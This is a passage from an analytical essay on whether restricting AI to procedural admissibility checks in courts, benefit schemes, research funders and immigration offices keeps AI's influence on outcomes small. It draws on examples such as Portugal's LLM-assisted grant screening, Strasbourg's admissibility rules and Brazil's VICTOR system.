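# Restricting AI to Procedural Admissibility Checks: Does It Limit AI's Influence?

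## What admissibility checks are and why AI is confined to them

An admissibility check tests whether an institution should consider a case at all. Courts, immigration departments, benefit offices and research funders run these checks before anyone judges the merits of a case. Many of these institutions now have AI run the checks and leave the judgement to people. They intend this restriction to keep AI's influence on outcomes small, but whether it does is an open question.

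A Portuguese scheme that reimburses people for making their homes more energy-efficient shows how the arrangement works. The country's Environmental Fund opened it in 2023 with a budget of €30 million and received about 80,000 applications. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe the AI system they built to help review the applications.

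Suppose the homeowner has put solar panels on her roof. She fills in a form and uploads the invoice, the property record and other supporting documents. Applicants sent eleven documents on average. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads them and extracts the buyer's name, the amount paid, and the number and power of the panels. The system then compares each detail with what she wrote on the form. It marks an item "No Verification Needed" if the two match and "Manual Check" if they differ, for example if one gives €1,254 for the invoice and the other €1,323. A reviewer then has to look at the items marked "Manual Check". The checklist has more than 80 items per application.

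All of this happens in the screening stage, the first stage of a decision, which determines whether a case will be judged at all. In the next stage, the merits stage, people decide what the case deserves. In the homeowner's case, a reviewer treats the marked checklist as a recommendation, asks her to clarify anything still unclear, and decides on her claim. She can appeal if she disagrees. About 26% of applicants appealed before the AI system was introduced, and about 20% did afterwards.

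The merits stage is admittedly thin in a scheme like this, where strict rules settle most of what a reviewer has to decide. It is much thicker in another Portuguese programme for which the same team built a system, one that helps small companies expand abroad. Reviewers there verify documents too, but they also read business plans of more than 50 pages and score them on several criteria. (The AI in that programme drafted summaries and preliminary scores as well, so it went beyond the restriction.)

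### The kinds of check

A completeness check tests whether the required forms, documents, fees and signatures are present. The registry of India's Supreme Court, the office that receives new cases, has built AI tools with the engineering institute IIT Madras to flag defects in electronic filings, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. One such defect is a missing annexure, a document that should accompany the pleadings. *The silent gatekeeper*, an article from Daksh, an Indian organisation that studies the courts, reports that over 200 advocates are using a prototype of these tools.

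An eligibility check tests whether the applicant or the application meets the stated conditions for being considered. In the Portuguese scheme, for example, the homeowner's extract from the property register must be no more than six months old when she applies.

An admissibility check, in the narrow sense, tests whether a body may or must consider a case. For example, a court may check whether it has jurisdiction over a dispute or whether an appeal arrived on time. The term can also refer to any check at the screening stage.

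Triage sorts cases by urgency, risk or route without formally rejecting any. For example, Canada's immigration department assigns visitor visa applications to officers based on the properties of each file, as the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* explains.

In practice one system may do several of these jobs. The Canadian department also uses automation to approve the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications, then sends them to an officer for the rest of the assessment. The officer next assesses "admissibility", which has its own meaning in Canadian immigration law, roughly whether the person may enter the country. This is a substantive question that the department mostly leaves to people.

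The line between checks and merits is not always clear either. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that advises governments on innovation policy, describes a grey zone between formal eligibility and merit, which it calls "interpretative compliance". This includes whether the costs are reasonable, whether the work plan is coherent, and whether the project fits the aims of the call. These questions come up before anyone asks how good the project is, but a reviewer cannot answer them by looking for a document. Technopolis would let AI assist with them only under supervision, and regards formal eligibility checks as AI's lowest-risk use.

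### Why institutions give AI this role

The most obvious reason is the volume of applications. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives figures from 12 partner research funders in six countries. Their application numbers rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who gathered the figures, suspect that applicants' use of AI accounts for a significant part of the rise, though they allow for other causes.

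The problem is worse in courts. According to the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford, India has a backlog of over 50 million cases, which would take its judges more than 300 years to clear at the current pace. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), Canada's IRCC also cited growing numbers of visa applications as one reason for automated sorting, which it said would free officers from clerical work.

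By comparison, AI checks take little time and money. The Portuguese system took about 90 seconds and cost about nine cents per application, and it processed all 80,000 in less than three weeks. Human review was still the slow part of the process, but Marques and colleagues report that the reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%.

Volume explains why an institution wants AI somewhere in the process, but not why it puts AI at the screening stage, since judging merits takes more of people's time than looking for signatures. There are three further reasons for that choice.

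One reason for confining AI to these checks is that the rules look mechanical; a deadline, for example, has either passed or not. Technopolis lists deadlines, mandatory forms, company status, location, tax compliance and spending thresholds as "largely rule-based checks", and Marques and colleagues call their verification task "highly deterministic". The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft that the court published for comment in June, takes a similar view. It classes "defect scrutiny" as an administrative function, along with computing fees and scheduling hearings, and reserves "adjudicatory" for work that applies law to facts to determine someone's rights or obligations.

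A good deal hangs on that classification. Under the draft, courts may use AI to find defects in new filings, given written approval and an officer to supervise. But no court may reach a judgment, an order or a finding of fact by algorithm alone, and no authority may relax that ban. Officers must ordinarily take reasonable care to verify AI output before they use it. For purely administrative tools the drafters waive this: once the judiciary's AI Secretariat has certified such a tool as reliable, nobody has to verify its output beforehand. (European lawmakers drew a comparable line when they gave the "narrow procedural task" a category of its own in the EU's AI Act.)

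Accountability is another reason. Institutions want the person who answers for the final decision to be the one who actually made it. The drafters in India say that accountability rests exclusively on the officer, who may not plead that the AI was opaque or made something up. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, goes further. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), from the ERC's Scientific Council, tells reviewers that "assessing scientific merit and forming judgment are human responsibilities". Reviewers may use AI to polish the grammar of a review, but not to summarise the proposal as a substitute for reading it, draft the review, or check the review for missing points. These limits apply even when the model runs on a private computer.

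Other funders have similar policies. Most prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching, such as pairing applications with suitable assessors, according to *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) from DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions assess research.

Canada's immigration department applies accountability to refusals in particular. None of its AI tools "can make or recommend refusals", according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*; only officers can. This is one-way screening, a design in which the AI may pass or speed up a case but may not reject it. Some institutions that confine AI to checks are less strict. For example, a tool that flags a court filing as defective gives a reason to refuse it, even though the tool doesn't make the refusal.

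The last reason is evidence that AI is more reliable on objective criteria than on subjective ones. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three language models with human experts as judges of research plans, on 100 samples. Models and experts agreed in 78–84% of cases on whether a plan addressed its requirements, but in only 50–66% on whether it would be clear how to execute the plan. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a similar split between questions with a verifiable answer and questions that depend on someone's situation. In healthcare, for example, the AI judges tended to overlook whether a patient could afford or obtain the care. The paper bases this part on a few hand-picked items, which it offers as illustration, not proof.

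The pattern also appeared in a real selection process at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that screeners working without AI agreed with 59% of the AI's rejections on objective criteria and 24% of its rejections on subjective ones. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna recommend that MIT Solve let AI screen on the objective criteria, then have people review the rest.

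This evidence is limited because the figures measure agreement with people, which is only a stand-in for being right, and people do not agree much with one another about merit. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had AI models score 2,267 British grant proposals and compared the scores with those of the original reviewers. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the proposals in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the reviewers' correlation with each other, which was 0.24. Members of the final funding panels agreed more with each other (0.38), but the model agreed less with them (0.14).

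The study also used fairly small models that could run inside the funder's secure system, and they saw only two sections of each proposal, so it probably understates what AI can do. A low score on subjective criteria may mean that the AI judges badly or that there is no agreed answer. An institution could reasonably leave judgments of merit to people in either case, because an AI that judges badly will choose the wrong cases, and where there is no agreed answer, someone should at least be answerable for the choice.

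MIT Solve's own screeners classed whether an application is "complete, appropriate, and intelligible" as a subjective criterion, though one might expect it to be objective.

### The argument in four premises

These reasons explain why the restriction appeals to institutions. They don't yet add up to the claim that it keeps AI's influence small. Influence here means the share of cases whose final outcome would differ if the AI's check were removed or replaced, a quantity that takes some care to measure. To get from the restriction to low influence, a defender needs something like the following premises:

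1. AI can make the check without judging the merits.
2. Formal requirements do not change who succeeds, because a case that fails them was undeserving or can be corrected.
3. People catch wrongful rejections.
4. Cases that pass reach the decider unaffected by the check.

The conclusion is that AI then has little influence on outcomes, however many cases it checks.

Premise 1 is about the content of the check. A clerk could check whether the homeowner's invoice matches her form without having any opinion on whether solar panels are a good use of public money. If all checks are like this, AI can make them without taking over any part of the decision that the institution meant to keep for people.

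The check stops the remaining cases, some of them correctly because the application does break a rule. Premise 2 concerns these. A defender might say that an applicant who doesn't meet the conditions had no claim, and that one who forgot a document can send it. Institutional practice gives some support to the second point. The Portuguese reviewers sent applicants about two requests for clarification per application, both before and after the AI system arrived, and a court registry can return a defective filing for correction. On this view, a formal requirement causes a deserving applicant some delay and trouble but doesn't change the outcome.

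The AI stops other cases by mistake, perhaps because it took a blurry scan for a missing page. A wrongful rejection occurs when a case that would have succeeded on the merits is stopped at the screening stage. Premise 3 is that people notice and undo wrongful rejections, which they may do by reviewing what the AI flags, as in Portugal, or by hearing appeals. A rescue occurs when a reviewer puts back a case that the AI had marked for removal. The premise doesn't require the AI to be accurate. An error-prone check would have little influence on outcomes if reviewers rescued every deserving case, though it would waste a lot of their time.

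Premise 4 concerns the cases that pass the check. AI could also affect their outcomes if the check changed what the decider saw or expected, or when the case came up. A defender replies that a pass means only that the case may be heard, and that the decider then reads the file and judges it afresh, just as the European Research Council expects its reviewers to read each proposal in full.

The argument applies even if the check is common and important. If the premises hold, a funder could use AI to check every application and still fund almost the same projects as before. The following sections examine how much a screening stage can decide, then test premise 1 in the courts, premise 2 in benefits and court filings, premise 3 in research grants, and premise 4 in triage.

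## How much a screening stage can decide

An application succeeds only if it passes the screening stage and the people at the merits stage then approve it. Screening can therefore block a case that they would have approved, but it can't grant approval, because they still decide every case that passes.

A merits panel can also reject any proposal that reaches it, but only after someone has read the proposal and formed a view. Because screening comes first, nobody learns how the panel would have judged the proposals that screening stops. The institution therefore gets no evidence of its screening mistakes unless it goes back and samples those proposals.

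### Power over what gets considered

Political scientists have argued about this kind of power since the 1960s, when American scholars disagreed about who ran their cities. Sociologists tended to find a small elite in charge, while political scientists, who studied who got their way in particular decisions, tended to find that power was widely spread. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that studying decisions reveals only one face of power. They said people also exercise power by sustaining "values and rules of procedure" that keep certain issues from coming up at all, which leaves no decision for a researcher to study.

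Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from New Haven, where the political scientist Robert Dahl had measured influence roughly by how often someone initiated or vetoed a policy. The city's Citizens Action Commission neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might be so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. Dahl himself had noted how good the mayor was at guessing what the commission would accept.

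A low rejection rate doesn't show that a screening stage is harmless. A court registry might turn away only 1% of filings because lawyers have stopped bringing the kinds of case it rejects. A count of submitted cases leaves out the people whose cases were never filed.

In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community conducts its affairs. The distinction matters here because an AI check could shut people out without anyone intending it. Debnam also thought their approach was little help in empirical work, but that complaint has less force here because an institution usually publishes its formal requirements and can record each rejection.

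Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay gave a more exact account of gatekeeping in 1983, in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees*. They modelled a legislative committee that decides whether a bill reaches the full chamber. To take some invented figures, suppose a programme now gets $40 million, most members of the chamber want $60 million, and the committee wants $45 million. If the committee releases a bill, the members will amend it to $60 million. The committee likes that less than the present $40 million, so it keeps the bill. A committee that wanted $55 million would release it. In neither case does the committee get its own figure. (It would have much more power if the members couldn't amend the bill. It could then propose $45 million, which they would accept as better than $40 million.)

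An AI confined to admissibility checks has roughly the same power as a legislative committee whose bills can be amended. It can reject a case, which leaves the applicant with nothing, or pass it to people who can decide it as they like.

The comparison with committees probably overstates the AI's power. A committee decides which bills to block by anticipating what the chamber would do with them, whereas an institution sets up an admissibility check to apply requirements regardless of what the panel would prefer. Committees can also do more than block bills. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) traces their power to the rules on the order of proposing, amending and especially vetoing. The last stage, in which the two chambers of Congress settle their differences over a bill, is important because it lets committees adjust the result after the chamber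 has acted. An AI that only checks admissibility has no such later chance to change the outcome. The House also has a procedure for taking a bill away from a committee that fails to act on it, and many institutions similarly let a reviewer reinstate a case or an applicant appeal. How much this weakens the AI's veto depends on how often people use those routes.

### Why a veto isn't half the power

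The index of voting power that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 is a standard way to measure the power of a veto. It is based on every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's index is the share of orders in which that voter is pivotal.

When two players must both agree, they can join the coalition in only two orders. Whoever joins second completes it, so each player is pivotal in one of the two orders and has a power index of one half. By this measure, an AI that checks for missing signatures has as much power over a grant as the panel that reads the proposal.

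The result gets stranger with more checks, because the panel's share of the power shrinks. If an application must pass five checks and then a panel, there are six players, and the pivotal one is always the last to arrive. Each player is last in a sixth of the possible orders, so the five checks together would have five sixths of the power and the panel one sixth.

The index gives these answers because it depends only on who can block whom, not on how the players behave. It is the same for a check that passes every deserving case as for one that rejects cases at random. That is fine if the question is what the rules allow, since a faulty software update could make the AI stop every application overnight. But the argument for the restriction is about how many outcomes the AI does change, and a check that seldom errs may change very few.

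### Counting the outcomes that change

Influence in this sense is the difference between outcomes under the AI's check and outcomes under some alternative, so it depends on the alternative. If the alternative is no check, every case goes on to the merits stage, so the AI's check can only prevent successes. If the alternative is a clerk, the clerk will stop some cases too. A clerk who misreads exactly the same blurry scans as the AI would produce the same outcomes, so the AI would have no influence relative to the clerk, even though some people lose grants because of the check. An AI more lenient than the clerk does have influence, because some of the extra cases it lets through will succeed.

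Here is an invented example. A funder receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 would succeed if all of them reached the panel. The AI's recall is 90%, so it passes 90 of those 100 and stops ten. (Real figures for recall in grant screening are a separate matter.)

If the funder supports every project that meets its standard, ten applicants lose their grants and nothing else changes. Compared with no check, the AI changes 10 of 1,000 outcomes, an influence of 1%, and the acceptance rate falls from 10% to 9%. Benefits tend to work this way because one person's payment doesn't usually depend on another's.

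Now suppose the funder has exactly 100 grants to give. The panel receives only 90 of the applications it would have chosen, so it gives the other ten grants to the next best applications that passed screening. Ten applicants lose grants and ten others gain them, so 20 outcomes change, or 2% of the total. The acceptance rate is 10% either way, so a funder that looked only at how many grants it awarded would not notice the change.

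Whether 2% is small depends on the comparison. Most of the 1,000 applications would have failed anyway, so no check could take a grant from them. Even a check that stopped all 100 of the panel's choices would change at most 200 outcomes, those of the 100 applicants who lost grants and the 100 who replaced them. The AI in the example changes 20 outcomes, a tenth of that maximum, and an applicant who deserved a grant has a one in ten chance of losing it.

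The loss to the funder may still be minor, because the ten replacements could be nearly as good as the ten they replaced. Thelwall and colleagues found that reviewers of the same British proposals agreed only weakly, so a different panel would probably have changed some of the winners too. A funder could reasonably accept ten more swaps if they were random, but they may not be, for instance if the AI has trouble with documents from a particular country.

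### Several checks in a row

Most cases face more than one check. A bill in the US Congress must get through "a gauntlet of veto gates", a phrase that *Setting the Agenda*, a book on the House of Representatives, borrows from earlier work on Congress. The gates include at least one subcommittee and one full committee in each chamber. A grant application may have to pass separate checks on its deadline, the applicant's status, the documents, the budget and the signatures.

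In a second invented example, each of five such checks has 98% recall, and their errors are independent. About 90% of deserving cases (0.98⁵) pass all five. So five checks that each look very reliable together lose about as many deserving cases as the single check with 90% recall.

The result doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. If no deserving application failed more than one check, the five checks would wrongly reject 2% each, or 10% in total, which is only slightly more. The total shrinks only when the errors overlap. If the same 2% of deserving applications failed every check, the total would be 2%.

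However, the counterfactual measure can understate AI's influence when checks overlap. Suppose an unreadable scan makes an application fail all five checks. Removing any one check doesn't change the outcome, because the other four still stop the application, so each check seems to have no influence. But the application would go through if all five were removed. An institution that evaluates its AI tools one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. To measure AI's influence at the screening stage, it has to remove all the AI's checks together.

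Small error rates also matter when checklists are long. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the AI handles each of the 80-odd items on the Portuguese home-energy checklist correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. About 8% of flawless applications would then get at least one wrong mark. In Portugal a mark only prompts a reviewer to look, so the errors would take up staff time. A scheme that rejected applications for a single mark would turn those applicants away.

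### One filter, many institutions

People who fail in one place often try another. How much this helps depends on whether both places use the same filter.

In a third invented example, a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her at the screening stage. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same filter and she sends them the same documents, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 20%. Qualified applicants average one wrongful rejection in either case. An employer that measured its own error rate would find 20% in both cases and couldn't tell which one it was in.

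*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It mentions the worry that some applicants will be locked out everywhere, but its proof concerns employers. In the model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human. Under fairly mild conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which both firms do best to choose the algorithm, yet they hire worse people on average than if both had used humans. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets no independent evaluation and has to take the next name on the same list, including any errors in the ranking.

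*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure the effect on applicants. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more repeated failure than chance would produce. For the five employers with one filter, the result is 0.2 divided by 0.00032, or 625. On benchmark datasets, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for models built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

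*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual use. It covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. An algorithm for each position then recommended them or not, and employers seldom looked further at those it didn't recommend. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The paper compares this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

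The real filters were much less extreme than the invented example. The vendor ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people had to apply more widely than if the models had been independent. In a simulation where applicants tried a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications instead of 10 to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%.

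This study supports only limited conclusions about admissibility checks. The games were supposed to predict who would do well in a job, which is much closer to judging merit than checking for a signature is. The study also doesn't show that the rejections were wrongful, since some of the people rejected for every position may have suited none of them.

Using different AI models doesn't make the errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. It also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same CVs and interviewed the top quarter.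 About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

A more recent experiment suggests that some of this agreement is deserved. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten language models a job vacancy with two made-up applicants and asked which one to call back. They tested each model before and after post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise was not due to demographic bias, and probably happened because the post-trained models were better at identifying qualified applicants. But the models also shared a bias against older applicants. This rejection rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for those under 40, and their qualifications don't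 explain the gap.

#### Does a shared filter exclude more people?

Raghavan later criticized this whole worry in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written with Brian Hedden (2026). They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm is at the top of the list for the second. They argue that examples like the one with five employers seem alarming because they rest on an unstated assumption that more people get hired when the filters differ. They also see some advantages in sharing an algorithm. For example, discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many.

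Other work on hiring supports this. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, showed that when firms share an algorithm, applicants on average end up at firms they like better, because those who get offers get more of them and can choose. Kim and colleagues also found this in their simulations. Sharing mainly hurts people who apply to many firms. With random, independent rankings, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

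The objection is right about jobs, at least where their number is fixed. But the AI still has influence, because Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm will probably leave different people without work. The same happened with the 100 fixed grants, where the total stayed the same but 20 outcomes changed.

The objection also barely applies to institutions that have no fixed number of places. If several benefit offices use the same document reader and it can't read a particular kind of payslip, people with those payslips go without benefits, and nobody else gets their money. Similarly, if every registry sends back a litigant's filing, nobody else gets a hearing in their place. In courts and benefit offices, a shared filter could therefore increase the number of people excluded, as well as change who they are.

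### The rule and the system that applies it

The errors discussed so far have all been the AI's own. A check also correctly stops people who broke a rule, many of whom would have succeeded without the check. It would be odd to attribute those outcomes to the AI.

A hypothetical version of the Portuguese scheme keeps the rule that the property extract must be no more than six months old. Of 1,000 homeowners who qualify in every other way, 40 send an older extract and get no chance to replace it. The AI stops 38 of them and misses two. It also stops six people whose extracts are recent enough but badly scanned.

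Compared with having no rule, applying the rule exactly changes 40 outcomes, or 4%. This influence belongs to the officials who wrote the rule, and it would be just as large if a careful clerk did the checking. These 40 outcomes are the relevant ones for judging whether the scheme is too fussy. The AI's influence is the difference between applying the rule exactly and applying it as the AI does. That is eight outcomes, or 0.8%, made up of the two people it wrongly paid and the six it wrongly refused. Comparing the AI's check with no check gives 44, which mixes the rule's influence with the AI's.

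This division works because the rule defines exactly what counts as a breach. Many systems have to fill in part of the rule themselves, and this discretion adds to their influence. In the hiring data from Bommasani and colleagues, an employer shaped its filter mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees as examples of people who were good at the job. The vendor's algorithm compared how they and other people played the games to work out which patterns to look for. The system recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It is hard to say who wrote this rule, because the employer picked the examples, the vendor picked the method and the cut-off, and the training produced the weights.

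Such a filter can have effects that nobody chose. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model, and its overall figures looked acceptable by the usual American test. Under that test, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny if it is both significantly lower than the most successful group's and less than four fifths of it. But when the researchers applied the test to each position separately, about 11% of the positions they could test failed it for Black applicants.

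Document checks involve less discretion, but still some. An invoice and a form that differ by €70 plainly don't match. How to treat a difference of 40 cents, or a surname with an accent in only one of the documents, is less obvious. If the scheme's rules don't cover such cases, either whoever configures the system decides how to treat them, or the model decides case by case.

A defender of the restriction might reply that the problem is just poor design. If the rule is clear and the AI applies it perfectly, the AI has no influence, and all the effects come from the rule. This is correct when the AI is compared with a clerk who applies the rule equally well, since the outcomes would be the same. Bachrach and Baratz would presumably agree that the people who maintain the rule hold the power.

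But AI seldom replaces a perfect clerk. Suppose the clerks in the invented scheme had stopped only 25 of the 40 homeowners with old extracts, because they missed some dates and accepted some extracts that were only a few days too old. An AI that makes no mistakes would stop all 40, and 15 people would lose money they would have received before. The officials who wanted strict enforcement may fairly be held responsible for this if they knew how lenient their clerks had been. If they didn't, they changed 15 outcomes without deciding to. Either way, replacing the clerks with AI changed those outcomes, which is what the counterfactual measure counts.

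Cheaper checking might also affect which rules officials adopt. When each extra requirement takes staff time to check, officials have a reason to leave out those that hardly matter. If an AI can do the checking for a few cents, that reason mostly disappears. Whether officials would then add requirements is an empirical question, and comparing a perfect AI with a perfect clerk under the same rules can't answer it.

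The defender's reply also depends on a rule that can be applied perfectly. A six-month limit comes close, but two careful people can interpret a requirement that costs be "reasonable" differently without either making an error. If an AI checks that requirement, its interpretation determines which applications the panel sees.

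## Courts: when admissibility requires a judgement of the merits

Premise 1 is that AI can check admissibility without judging the merits. Courts are a good place to test this, because lawyers have long argued about where admissibility ends and the merits begin, and because some courts already use AI at the admissibility stage. Whether the premise holds depends largely on which check the court gives to the AI.

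Admissibility tests form a rough scale:

| Kind of test | Examples | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Fee paid, deadline met | Compare a date or an amount with a rule |
| Interpretive | Jurisdiction, standing (whether the person has enough of a stake to sue) | Read the facts or the argument and apply a legal concept |
| Merits-based | "Manifestly ill-founded", "real prospect of success" | Estimate whether the person would win |

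Premise 1 is most plausible for mechanical tests, though even these are sometimes less mechanical than they look. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has struggled for years with deadlines that run over a local holiday. Martins (2022) wrote a thesis on its case law about how an appellant proves that the holiday took place. A program that used only the national calendar would count such an appeal as late. Since 2024, Brazilian law has told courts to let an appellant who omitted this proof supply it, or to overlook the omission if the information is already in the electronic file. So besides counting the days, the checker has to look for evidence of a holiday in the file and, if there is none, give the appellant a chance to provide it.

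Interpretive tests require closer reading. An appeal to the STJ must identify the provisions of federal law that it claims the lower court violated. The court applied this rule in *Agravo em Recurso Especial n. 1.598.445-SP*, a tax dispute between the state of São Paulo and an internet company. A program can easily search a brief for article numbers. But a lawyer may cite an article without arguing that anyone violated it, so someone has to decide whether the brief makes that argument. That person needs to understand the case, but doesn't need a view on who should win.

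With merits-based tests, the checker does need a view on who should win.

### "Manifestly ill-founded" in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that one of 46 European states has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 35 of the Convention sets the conditions for admissibility, which range from procedural checks to judgements of the merits. Applicants must first use the remedies available in the state concerned, then apply within four months of the final decision there. The Court rejects anonymous applications and repeats of earlier ones. It also rejects applications that fall outside the Convention, that abuse the right to apply, or that concern no significant disadvantage (unless respect for human rights requires the Court to examine the case). Finally, it rejects any application that is "manifestly ill-founded".

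The Court's guide to admissibility applies "manifestly ill-founded" to much more than obviously hopeless complaints. An application is manifestly ill-founded if a preliminary look at its substance shows no appearance of a violation. The guide describes four main groups: complaints that ask the Court to act as another court of appeal, complaints where there has clearly or apparently been no violation, complaints without enough evidence, and complaints that are confused or far-fetched.

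Suppose a man says the police beat him during an arrest. To decide whether his complaint is manifestly ill-founded, a judge has to ask whether the medical records support him, whether the police had reason to use force, and whether the national courts investigated properly. A full chamber would ask the same questions at greater length. The Court has even declared complaints manifestly ill-founded after inviting written arguments from both sides and giving detailed reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "manifestly".

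Most of the clear cases go to a single judge, a procedure that member states introduced in 2010 because the Court was drowning in applications. It works like this:

1. Lawyers in the Court's registry examine the application and prepare a proposal.
2. A judge elected for a different country from the one complained about considers it, with help from a rapporteur, who is an experienced member of the registry.
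3. The judge may declare the application inadmissible if this needs no further examination. That decision is final, and the applicant can't appeal.
4. If the matter is less clear, the judge passes it to a committee of three judges or a chamber of seven.

The Court doesn't publish these single-judge decisions. Since 2017 applicants have generally received short individual reasons, where before they got a standard letter.

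This stage ends most applications. According to the Court's statistics, it disposed of 36,819 applications in 2024 and declared 25,990 of them (71%) inadmissible or struck them out. The share was 82% in 2023, and it fell mainly because the Court decided many more applications by judgment. These figures overstate the role of the merits-based test, since they include late applications, settlements and cases that applicants dropped.

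The UN Human Rights Committee has treated some of these rejections as decisions on the merits. Several European states do not allow it to hear a complaint that another international body has already examined, and the Committee has held that a Strasbourg rejection can count as such an examination if it involved some consideration of the merits. In 2013 it made an exception for María Cruz Achabal Puertas, who said that Spanish police had tortured her in detention. Strasbourg had found no appearance of a violation, but the Committee thought Strasbourg's reasoning too brief to count. It heard the complaint and found that Spain had violated the ban on torture. The case shows that a complaint can fail at the screening stage in one body and succeed on the merits in another, though a single case cannot show how common such errors are.

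An AI told to check admissibility under Article 35 would therefore have to predict whether the applicant has a case, and premise 1 would be false. A defender could reply that the Court should have AI check only whether applications meet the four-month limit and whether they are anonymous. Premise 1 would then be true, but only because the AI would be doing much less than "checking admissibility" suggests.

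### Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and VICTOR

Brazil has gone further than most countries in putting AI into its courts, at least in the number of projects. The news site Itabira Online counted at least 140 AI projects in the judiciary in early 2025, but only 63 systems in use. Most of the systems in use grouped similar cases or sorted documents into categories.

VICTOR, one of the oldest, is used by the Supreme Federal Court (STF), which decides constitutional questions. An appeal to the STF must raise an issue of "general repercussion", one whose economic, political, social or legal importance goes beyond the two parties. The STF decides such an issue once, as a numbered "theme", and lower courts then apply the answer to similar cases.

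The STF developed VICTOR with the University of Brasília and launched it in 2018. The system first converts scanned pages into text. It then works out where each document in the file begins and ends, and labels the main ones, such as the judgment under appeal and the petition. Finally, it suggests which theme the appeal belongs to, if any. Barroso and Mello (2025) explain in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* that when an appeal matches a theme the STF has already decided, the STF can refuse the appeal and return the case to the court it came from.

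The first steps are close to clerical work, but the last step, matching the appeal to a theme, can settle the case. Suppose a retired teacher appeals over how the state calculated her pension, and the STF has already ruled against claimants on a pension theme. If VICTOR matches her appeal to that theme and staff agree, she has effectively lost. Her lawyer might argue that the precedent doesn't apply because her pension falls under a different law. Whoever makes the match has to decide whether that difference matters, which is often the main legal question in the case.

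The published evidence on VICTOR mostly covers the clerical steps. Its developers reported in 2018 that a neural network labelled documents correctly about 90% of the time. Dias Toffoli, then the STF's president, said that VICTOR did a sorting job in five seconds that took staff 44 minutes. Neither figure measures how often VICTOR suggests the wrong theme, or how many of those errors remain after review.

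People do review the results. In the STF's workflow for appeals, staff record on standard forms whether an appeal has a formal defect and which theme it fits, and software turns the completed forms into a draft order. Barroso, who was the STF's president until 2025, and Mello say that all the court's AI tools operate under human supervision, but they don't say how often staff reject a suggestion. They also describe a later tool, VictorIA, which groups similar cases so that the STF can decide one and return the rest. The grouping matters too, because a case in the wrong group may never get its own hearing.

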